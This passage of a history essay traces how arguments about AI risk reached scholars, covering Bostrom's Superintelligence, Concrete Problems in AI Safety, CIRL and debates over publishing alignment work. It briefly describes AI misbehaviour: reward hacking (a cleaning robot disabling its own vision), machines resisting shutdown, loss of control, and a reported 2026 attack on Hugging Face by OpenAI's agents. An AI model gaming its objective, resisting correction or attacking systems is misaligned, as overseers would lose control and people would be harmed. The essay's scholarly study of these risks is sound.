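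The publisher's name also mattered. An argument that had appeared on a website or in a transhumanist journal now came from Oxford University Press, so a professor could mention it without first explaining who the author was. The publisher's page for *Superintelligence* describes the book both as original material based on new research and as suitable for general readers because it explains its new terms.

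### How a university press reviews a book

Trade publishers and university presses both consider whether a book will sell, but a university press also asks scholars to assess it. For a standard scholarly book, Oxford University Press sends the proposal, with any chapters that exist, to at least two outside experts, who usually know the author's identity but stay anonymous themselves. The author responds to their comments. The proposal also goes to the Press's Delegates, Oxford academics from many disciplines who have the final say on which titles it publishes.

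This differs from journal review in what the reviewers see and what they decide. A journal referee gets a finished article of perhaps twenty pages, often without the author's name, and can demand changes to a particular paragraph. A book reviewer may see only a plan and some chapters, and judges whether the book is worth writing and whether this person should write it. The Association of American University Presses' *Best Practices for Peer Review* (2016) treats strong reviews as necessary but not enough, since a press must also consider its budget and whether the book suits its list. In its 2022 annual report, Oxford University Press says its Delegates sometimes back books whose arguments they strongly reject.

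Oxford lets its review process vary from title to title, and the reviewers of *Superintelligence* remain anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how hard they pushed. The imprint is good evidence that some experts thought the book serious, but weak evidence that anyone checked the argument step by step. Some of that checking happened elsewhere. Bostrom thanked a long list of people who had read drafts, and from September 2014 Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, led a reading group on LessWrong that worked through the book week by week for more than half a year. The group probably read the book more closely than any press would pay for, although most participants were already sympathetic.

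### Readers and critics

Muehlhauser had forecast that Bostrom's book would be published by mid-2015. It came out in time and was a surprise success. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that it had reached the top 25 of the *New York Times* list for nonfiction e-books, ahead of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. That is impressive for a dense book from a university press, but Kahneman's book had been out for nearly three years, and a bestseller list shows only how a book sold relative to others that week.

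Famous readers and the press gave *Superintelligence* publicity that few philosophy journal articles get. On 2 August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned, and in March he recommended the book on stage at a conference in China. The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and *The Economist* reviewed it within weeks of publication, and in November 2015 the *New Yorker* ran a long profile of Bostrom.

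The book also brought Bostrom critics from outside his circle, a benefit Muehlhauser had hoped to get from journals. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed it in 2015 in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals. He objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity and assumed that enough of it would bring almost unlimited power. He also thought Bostrom had made the ethical problem look too hard. Davis suggested picking some admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

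MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that a machine could understand such an instruction perfectly well and not care about it. The same distinction between understanding and caring caused trouble over the Outcome Pump. Bostrom's critics had some excuse for missing it, because much of the book is about the difficulty of writing human values into code. Davis's proposal looks less fanciful now that companies train chatbots on written principles, though following an instruction in conversation is a much weaker requirement than the one Bostrom was worried about.

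The philosopher John Searle made a more basic objection in the *New York Review of Books*. He argued that computers have no beliefs or desires, so talk of a malicious superintelligence makes no sense. Bostrom had answered this two years earlier in the 2012 paper, where he wrote that a system could pursue a goal very effectively without anything resembling beliefs or desires, just as a chess program already beats people without wanting to.

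Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, criticized Bostrom's evidence about timing. Bostrom had relied partly on a survey he ran with Müller, which included people from the Thessaloniki conference. Only 170 of the 549 people contacted replied, 29 of them from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers. In 2016 Etzioni asked the fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent said more than 25 years, and the rest said never. He took this to show that experts didn't see a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't need an early date, and that something more than 25 years away could still be worth preparing for. Their logic was right, and Etzioni had a point about the survey, though fewer than half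 of the fellows answered his own.

Ben Garfinkel, one of the more probing critics, worked at Bostrom's own institute. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the classic arguments relied heavily on a sudden jump in ability, and that the possibility of strange goals was little evidence of which goals developers would actually produce. Superintelligence had been selling and drawing praise for six years, but Garfinkel was struck by how few people had written careful criticism of arguments on which many had based their careers.

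### Did the book cause what followed?

According to the short biography on Bostrom's website, the book "helped spark a global conversation about the future of AI". The reviews and endorsements are enough to support that modest claim. People often make stronger claims about three events of 2015.

About 80 people attended the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, including Bostrom, Musk and senior researchers from companies and universities. It produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and an attached list of research priorities cited Bostrom's book. But the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, had started in March 2014, and its founders, among them the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were worried about AI before the book appeared. In spring 2014, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking, Russell and Frank Wilczek had published a newspaper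 article on the subject, timed for the film *Transcendence*. Google had also just bought the AI company DeepMind, which made powerful AI seem less remote. The book gave the participants a shared text and may have made some of them readier to come, but the conference would probably have happened without it.

Musk's $10 million donation, announced days later, is better documented. His tweet proves that he had looked at the book, but not that it changed his mind, because in June 2014, before it was on sale, he had told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI. He has also said that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, alerted him to the danger in 2012. When he announced the gift, Musk pointed to the open letter and to "leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", so by his own public account the researchers' endorsement prompted it. Some of the money went to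 a research centre on AI policy under Bostrom's direction, which was awarded $1.5 million in the Future of Life Institute's first grants in July 2015.

OpenAI is the most interesting case because the documents mention the book but also suggest another explanation for its founding. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In May he told Musk, in an email that came out in Musk's later lawsuit, that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December.

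Bostrom's argument seems to have helped convince Altman that the stakes were enormous. The decision to build a rival laboratory came from a judgement about Google, and Bostrom had warned in the book that competing projects might skimp on safety to stay ahead. He later published an article in *Global Policy* on the risks of openness in AI development, when openness was OpenAI's declared policy. If the book helped create OpenAI, it had an influence that Bostrom might not have wanted, much like the case of Ahmed and colleagues' imagined student but on a much larger scale.

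### Citations

Scholars cite the book more than the papers. Academic Influence, a site that ranks academics, puts *Superintelligence* first in its profile *Nick Bostrom* with 611 citations, followed by an article on cognitive enhancement (drugs and other ways of improving thought) with 515. If the site lists his works by citation count, none of the four AI papers had more than 515 at the time, although three of them came out more than a decade before the book. The comparison is rough because the profile is undated and Google Scholar, which searches more widely, counts thousands of citations for the book.

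The gap doesn't mean that the book persuaded more scholars, because the book is convenient to cite for the whole subject, even for authors who mention it only to dismiss it, whereas anyone who cites *The Superintelligent Will* probably wants one of its two theses. The book also contains both theses, so some of its citations are for ideas from the paper.

### Tegmark, Russell and Ord

Three later writers went straight to trade publishers, each writing for a different audience. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a short story in which a secretive team builds an AI, earns a fortune with it and gradually takes over the world. Tegmark then asks readers what kind of future they want, and spends far more pages than Bostrom on hopeful futures. Barack Obama named the book among his favourites of 2018.

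Russell, who had co-written the standard university textbook on AI, wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) partly as a criticism of his own field. He argued that researchers had defined success as building machines that pursue a fixed objective, and that this definition gets worse as the machines improve. He wanted machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out unsure what those are and learn about them by watching people. Such a machine would have a reason to let itself be switched off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has got something wrong. Russell and his students had already worked through simple versions of this in conference papers, so machine-learning researchers could check the mathematics. In 2021 the BBC invited him to give its Reith Lectures, which put the argument on national radio.

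Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, returned to the subject of the 2002 paper in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI that doesn't do what people want at one in ten, much higher than for any other single danger he considered. Bostrom's 2002 paper had ranked AI behind nanotechnology and nuclear war. Ord said his numbers were rough judgements, but they spread easily because a journalist can quote "one in ten" without explaining orthogonality. Yudkowsky and Soares published their own trade book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025.

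Ord's book also reached a head of government. In a speech about climate change at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2021, Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord as saying that humanity was just old enough to get itself into serious trouble.

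## Concrete Problems in AI Safety: writing for machine-learning researchers

Few machine-learning researchers engaged with the argument in *Superintelligence*. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. GiveWell writes in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that when it first considered funding work on AI risk, it tried to find out why the arguments "hadn't seemed to get much engagement from mainstream computer scientists".

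In June 2016, two groups published papers written in the language of machine-learning researchers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" stayed a preprint and became one of the most cited texts on AI safety. The other paper passed peer review at the field's largest conference, and one of its authors was still arguing about it with LessWrong users nearly ten years later.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

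*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design of an AI system. A designer normally gives the system an objective function, a formula that scores its performance, and the system learns to get a high score. The paper's main example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
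|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People can judge the work but can't check it often enough | Throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | The robot has to try things in order to learn | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
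| Distributional shift | The robot works somewhere unlike the place where it learned | Use factory cleaning methods in an office |

The vase is a small version of Yudkowsky's burning building, because nobody can list everything the robot mustn't damage. Amodei and colleagues asked whether a general penalty for disturbing the room might work instead:

score = reward for moving the box − penalty × difference between the room now and the room at the start

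A robot with this score would resist every change, including those that people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That is better, but standing still isn't always a safe baseline, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying something heavy can do a lot of damage. The result also depends on how the designer measures difference, since a spinning fan might count as unchanging or as constantly changing.

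Another idea was to penalise the robot for having too much influence. An existing measure, empowerment, captures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. But a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as a single bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. The penalty could even lead a robot to smash the vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that none of these proposals worked as it stood, and offered them as something for other researchers to try. For distributional shift, it suggested training a speech recogniser on standard recordings, then testing whether the system could estimate its own reliability on recordings with noise or unfamiliar accents.

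### Leaving out superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues cited the older literature in their introduction, but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They thought such scenarios led to imprecise speculation, and cited critics who had made that complaint, including Ernest Davis. They didn't argue for an intelligence explosion or estimate the chance of extinction. They mentioned only in passing the idea of a machine that stops people from switching it off, which is central to Bostrom's case. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own.

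That August, Amodei explained the choice in a Future of Life Institute interview (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He had become interested in safety while working on speech recognition, where a system that did very well on clean recordings of unaccented Americans did terribly on other voices. At Google he had seen an image classifier label Black people as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted problems he could test on a real system, correct and test again. He called this difference "more tactical". He thought that if the five problems arose in a system more powerful than people, the result would be something like Bostrom's scenarios.

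This made the paper easy to accept. Amodei said that the press had been positive and that even Oren Etzioni had praised the paper as the work of "the right people asking the right questions". Within months, though, Etzioni published his survey against Bostrom's case. He could endorse the whole paper without changing his mind about extinction, as presumably many other readers did.

### Employers, friends and the missing referees

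The authors' employers also helped. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a Google AI research group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. Olah announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". MIT Technology Review reported that Google was trying to find "a middle way" between alarm and dismissal. According to OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), people were already building some of the problems into Gym, its toolkit for testing learning agents.

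The paper's writers were closer to the older community than these affiliations suggest. Karnofsky (2016), a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described four of them as friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, and recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to judge whether the risks were tractable. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2013 strategy conversation between MIRI, Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's first round. The paper says that informal posts by two of its writers inspired parts of it, and it cites a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong in discussing low-impact agents. Forum writers later regularly reworked posts as preprints, but these ideas came out under the names of Google and OpenAI.

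"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" never appeared in a journal or conference. Google's publication list and the computer-science bibliography dblp give only the preprint. Its authors got detailed comments from colleagues such as Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, but they chose those readers themselves. The lack of referees seems to have done no harm, partly because machine-learning researchers read preprints anyway, and partly because the paper is a survey and a list of questions, with no experimental results for a referee to check.

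According to an online digest of the same name, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar by August 2025, a very large number for a paper on this subject. But someone who makes self-driving cars more robust in snow might also cite it, so the count is a poor measure of how many researchers worry about an AI catastrophe.

The authors' follow-up work is better evidence of influence. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people choose between pairs of short video clips, which takes far less effort than scoring every movement. The work was an attempt at scalable oversight, and it passed conference review. Companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots, including ChatGPT. The method made these systems better behaved and much easier to sell, so people who want AI development to slow down may have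 mixed feelings about it.

People concerned with present harms also criticised the narrow focus on accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe matched three of the problems with real cases. They found that the categories captured part of what had happened but missed much about the organisations and people around each system. This objection is fair, since a designer's mistaken formula is rarely the only thing that goes wrong, but the narrow focus also made the problems suitable for experiments.

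MIRI tried something similar that year. Taylor and colleagues (2016) set out eight research topics for machine-learning systems. One was how to train a system to notice when its data don't settle how to classify something, a problem close to distributional shift. Jessica Taylor presented the agenda to effective altruists in the MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. But MIRI's researchers wanted guarantees, such as that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after some period, and they admitted that these might seem extreme to people who used machine learning in ordinary settings.

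### A game between a person and a robot

The Berkeley paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016), was more mathematical. It offered a formal definition of what they called the value alignment problem. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out someone's goals by watching them act, assuming that they act as well as possible on their own. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what earns it.

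Their office-supplies example shows what changes. Suppose a woman values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. She can make two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If she acted alone, her best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, so the total would be:

92 × 0.51 = 46.92

If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She does better by teaching the robot than by demonstrating what she would do alone. More generally, the paper proves that the behaviour that is best in isolation needn't be best in the game.

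They also showed how to turn the game into a standard kind of problem in which one agent acts without seeing everything relevant, in this case what the woman wants. Researchers could then apply existing methods, though the calculations grew very quickly. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to make the calculation exponentially smaller without assuming a perfectly rational human.

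The main machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, accepted the 2016 paper. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues had already cited it as one approach to side effects, but warned that practical systems of this kind were a long way off.

### Hadfield-Menell and LessWrong

Nearly ten years later, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author and by then an academic researcher in AI safety, spent several days criticising LessWrong on Twitter. He thought the community seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. His first example was an economist who had posted a paper on alignment there, found that everyone attacked its assumptions and ignored what followed from them, and then gave up on the subject. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, asked for a link. Hadfield-Menell didn't want to identify the man, so he used his own paper as the example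 instead.

He said the paper was a language for describing a class of alignment problems precisely. He had never claimed to have solved alignment, he said, but people from the community had spent years telling him that his solution failed. He considered simplified assumptions a normal way to make progress in theory. He guessed that at least four out of five trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong had a similar experience.

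Habryka replied that few ideas had received more attention there. He counted over 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it, and said he had spent more than 50 hours on it himself. He thought the original paper was measured, but that Russell, its most prominent author, had been telling the public and other academics that this was how people should build AI. Habryka's main objection concerned the robot that lets people switch it off because it is unsure what they want. Once the robot has learned all it can from them, it learns nothing new when someone reaches for the switch, so it no longer has that reason to obey, even if what it learned is slightly wrong.

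They also disagreed about whether readers should judge a paper on its own. Hadfield-Menell thought they should, whoever wrote it and whatever a co-author said elsewhere, and pointed to blind review as evidence that academics share this ideal. Habryka thought it reasonable to take an author's books and talks into account, and said academics do so all the time. He also pointed out that Hadfield-Menell had never posted a correction on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell said he had explained the idea in person to many people from the community, and that the site's comments had put him off posting.

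Lawrence Chan, who had worked in Russell's group at Berkeley, agreed that Russell had presented the idea differently and that Hadfield-Menell hadn't posted. But he thought the typical commenter probably hadn't read the paper, and that the community had engaged with the weaker version of the idea. He guessed that about 25 hours of work on an explanatory post could have fixed much of this.

Habryka's figures show that the idea reached LessWrong's readers, but not whether they understood it. Hadfield-Menell is right that the paper itself offers a definition, but he was less reasonable in expecting readers to ignore what Russell said to a far larger audience. Peer review didn't prevent the misunderstanding either. Chan recalled that reviewers of later papers in the same line of research kept looking for an algorithm, and that they had harshly criticized one paper for lacking something it wasn't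 meant to provide.

### The texts researchers liked

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested some of these guesses about what machine-learning researchers want to read. They contacted randomly selected authors from three large machine-learning conferences of 2021. About 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table shows the overall ranking.

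| Place | Text or talk | Author at the time | Order of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *More Is Different for AI* (opening posts) | Jacob Steinhardt, machine-learning professor | Second |
| 2 | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | Vael Gates, who had interviewed AI researchers | Sixth |
| 3 | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Sam Bowman, language-processing researcher | First, with Russell |
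| 4 | *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* | John Schulman, OpenAI | Seventh |
| 5 | *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Stuart Russell, AI professor | First, with Bowman |
| 6 | *Current Work in AI Alignment* | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | Fifth |
| 7 | *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* | Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | Fourth |
| 8 | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher at Open Philanthropy | Third |

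Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material by their colleagues, and that texts popular among effective altruists might not persuade them. In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Three *Concrete Problems* co-authors appear in the table, but Christiano came only sixth, with a talk he had given to effective altruists, so technical credentials evidently weren't enough when the material was meant for a different audience.

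The differences near the top are small. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4. One reader calculated that if people liked the two equally, chance would still produce a gap that large about 29 percent of the time. That figure is rough because he treated the ratings as coming from two separate groups, although the same people gave both. Everyone got the texts in the same order, and the authors' names were visible. A researcher may judge the same argument more favorably when a famous colleague makes it than when a stranger does. Gates accepted that status probably mattered, but didn't expect to have the money or the access to researchers to test it.

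A more serious problem is that researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it. On LessWrong, commenters on the study noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One guessed that most researchers would read them and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real subfield. Gates discussed catastrophic risk throughout that talk and still came second, which is the best evidence against the idea that researchers reject the subject itself.

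Conversation may work better than reading. Gates had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, the alignment problem and whether they might work on it. Five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. They were reporting this to their interviewer, and the figure doesn't show which way their beliefs changed. Still, an interviewer, unlike a preprint, can answer objections as they come up.

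### What researchers believe now

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports its 2023 survey, in which 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Researchers were far less worried than people who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard, whose mean answer to an adapted version of the question was 50.5 percent.

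The next round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median had doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump like this without much change in opinion. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the answers were 10 percent or higher, and a couple of dozen lower ones would have brought the combined median below 10.

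Researchers' expectations about timing changed more. In 2023 their middle estimate for when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. A year later it was 2042. The date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation, so the answers depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found the names.

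In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most saw the greatest dangers in how people would use it and its effects on society. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Because the sample was 103 volunteers, these percentages are only a rough guide.

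Researchers inside the companies have become much more outspoken. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Amodei, now head of Anthropic, called on his blog for slower development and independent evaluators (Insider.gr, *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article). Christiano and Amodei had both co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set extreme scenarios aside, and were now warning publicly about the most advanced systems.

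The 2022 finding that researchers dislike talk of existential risk therefore looks out of date for a large minority of them, and perhaps for most. They probably still want empirical evidence, which is easier to provide now that companies report real incidents, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But few researchers seem to have learned the older argument. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Reading about the ideas may have made people worry, or those who weren't worried may have seen no reason to read about them.

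## From forum posts to arXiv and the Alignment Journal, 2021–2026

In January 2021 Adam Shimi, who published most of his alignment research on the Alignment Forum, argued there that the field needed its own journal. He thought forum authors got too little careful feedback, and that academics would more readily recognise refereed articles. He and two colleagues then wrote long reviews of a few forum posts, but the kind of journal he wanted didn't open until 2026.

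Vance and Muehlhauser had discussed much of this in 2012, when the question was how a handful of people at one institute should spend their time. By 2021 alignment researchers also worked at universities, AI companies and other nonprofits. Some of their forum posts would have interested machine-learning researchers, but few of those researchers ever saw them. A new journal would take years to set up, so people first considered a much easier way to reach that audience, putting the same work on arXiv.

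### Putting posts on arXiv

In August 2022 Jan Brauner, a machine-learning researcher, told LessWrong readers that many of their posts could easily be preprints. Anything on arXiv shows up in Google Scholar, where researchers look for papers, and the citations shown next to it make readers more likely to open it. A preprint also records who had an idea first, and it is easier to cite in a conference paper or a Wikipedia article. Brauner still thought most LessWrong posts didn't belong on arXiv. He had in mind long pieces of research such as Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which reached arXiv more than a year after Carlsmith first published it.

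The best argument for his proposal came from a commenter who used to write evidence summaries for decision makers in government and industry. This consultant almost always excluded research that wasn't listed on Google Scholar or in a publication repository, so an official relying on the summaries would be unlikely to learn of even a very good forum post. This is one person's account, but the practice is an ordinary one, and other consultants probably do something similar.

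Another commenter doubted that arXiv added anything except status. They argued that anyone who searched for an AI safety topic would already find LessWrong and the Alignment Forum at the top of the results, and that a web page is easier to read and search than a PDF. The point about search results is true for people who know the field's vocabulary, but the consultant's clients wouldn't have known what to type.

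Brauner thought that submitting a post to arXiv could take less than an hour if it already looked like a paper. David Holmes, a mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv, said submitting usually took him under 15 minutes. New authors may first need an endorsement from someone who has already published there, though a university email address is often enough.

### What the conversion cost

Other authors found it much harder. Neel Nanda had written a post about grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule behind them. He printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, whose moderators rejected it. He also paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most technical papers use, but the moderators rejected that version too, without giving a reason.

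The content can't have been the main problem. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety reported that one of the moderators had apparently liked it. Nanda and four co-authors later rewrote it as a full paper, which went onto arXiv in January 2023 and was accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. The moderators also rejected a PDF that Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on alignment and the brain, had made from a series of posts. He guessed that they disliked the layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the odd mix of subjects. He posted the PDF on another server.

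Hendrycks favoured putting the very best forum work on arXiv but suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a post that had taken less than 300 hours of work probably shouldn't go there. arXiv's moderators had told some professors that they would probably reject papers of the quality of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and he worried that a flood of converted posts would annoy the moderators.

Issa Rice gave the most exact figure for how long it takes to turn a post into a paper. He guessed that he had spent less than 20 hours writing a post about why some people work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what a rational agent is, which was MIRI's speciality. He logged 89 hours, more than two working weeks, turning it into a paper. His co-author David Manheim thought he had put in another 20 to 60, which brought the total to roughly 110 to 150. The comparison with the post makes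 conversion look worse than it was, because Rice had done most of the reading and thinking for the post during an earlier project.

Manheim thought the extra writing, figures and citations had improved the paper, but the scholarly style and the struggle with LaTeX margins had not. Other commenters proposed ways to make conversion easier. One of LessWrong's developers had nearly finished a feature for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs, and someone else wanted to pay a person to convert the best posts in bulk. Either would have saved authors the tedious part, but most of the 89 hours went on work that only someone who understood the argument could do. Nanda had paid $200 for a handsome PDF, and his paper was still rejected a second time.

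Manheim's papers drew uneven numbers of citations. In 2018 he helped turn a post by Scott Garrabrant of MIRI into a paper on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. The conversion took about a hundred hours. Other researchers cited the paper seven times in its first year and about fifty times in the years after, which is respectable for a conceptual paper by two people without university posts. Two other papers that Manheim put on arXiv in 2021, including the one with Rice, had no citations indexed by Google a year later. He expected conceptual work to get less attention than technical work, but still thought the papers were useful as references.

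### Why researchers stayed out of conferences

Turning a post into a preprint puts it in search results, but no referee has checked it. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong urging alignment researchers to also publish where academics already did. He had been asking people outside universities why they didn't, and Transformer quotes the three reasons they tended to give: the people they wanted to talk to were already working with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and didn't want to.

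The claim about already knowing the right people is unconvincing, because researchers who talk only to their colleagues can't find out who else would be useful. A co-author can help those who don't know how to write a paper, as Muehlhauser pointed out in 2011. Being too busy is the serious objection.

Krueger also offered what he called a cynical explanation. Work that hasn't been properly published has a moat, because newcomers have to talk to its author and better-qualified rivals can't easily replace it. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. A commenter replied that a forum post has no moat, since anyone can follow a link, and that if people were fooling themselves, they were more likely exaggerating the burden of academic publishing because the work is boring and frustrating. That seems the better explanation. Forum authors are, if anything, less protected than academics,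 because someone else can write up their idea as a paper and collect the citations.

Byrnes made the best case for staying out. He thought that for some people and projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would halve the time they had for research and for discussing it with other specialists, or do more harm if it changed what they chose to work on. He wrote that climate modellers should spend most of their time building better models and talking to other modellers in their own jargon, and that some people will always enjoy explaining the results to everyone else. He thought university researchers like Krueger were already doing this in alignment and would bring good ideas to the wider field.

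He also said he had no trouble reaching neuroscientists without papers, by talking to them, writing posts they could follow and reading their articles closely. Some, he said, had told him he might be the first person outside their own circle, apart from the referees, to read an article of theirs in detail. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time on journal articles.

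Manheim answered that researchers were overlooking a paper's value to others. The author does all the work of writing it, while most of the benefit goes to people who can then use it, so a person who asks only whether a paper is worth their own time will publish too little. Manheim granted that Byrnes did well without papers, but thought he was unusually energetic and noted that he had a PhD, which made strangers more willing to listen. A young researcher without one needs some other proof of competence. Manheim also thought that many forum posts contained mistakes or repeated work their authors hadn't heard of, which a referee would have caught at once. He recommended starting with arXiv, then perhaps submitting the paper to a journal for the feedback and deciding afterwards whether to go through with publication.

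Manheim is right about who does the work and who benefits, but his argument would apply to clear blog posts as well. Whether a refereed paper is worth the effort depends on numbers, and the only one anybody had was Rice's 89 hours. Another commenter accepted that the researchers' reasons were sincere but came to agree with Krueger, arguing that time was short. The plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world "when the time is right", and if advanced AI was close, that time had come.

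### What forums do well, and what they miss

Some people thought the academics should be the ones to change. Pablo (2022), a wiki editor on the EA Forum, quotes the founders of the Alignment Forum, who wrote in 2018 that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. They now thought an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". A neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong agreed, writing that experts discuss journal articles mostly in private, while anyone can read the discussion under a post. His old field had considered a similar system around 2003, and he thought only habit had kept it from switching.

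The case is a good one for posts that people discuss. Habryka could point to hundreds of comments on Hadfield-Menell's 2016 paper, where a conference would have supplied three or four reviews. But forum readers choose what to comment on, so popular authors get a lot of criticism and unknown ones may get none. Nobody is responsible for finding the one person who could spot the error in a proof. An outsider also can't tell from a long comment thread whether the argument held up.

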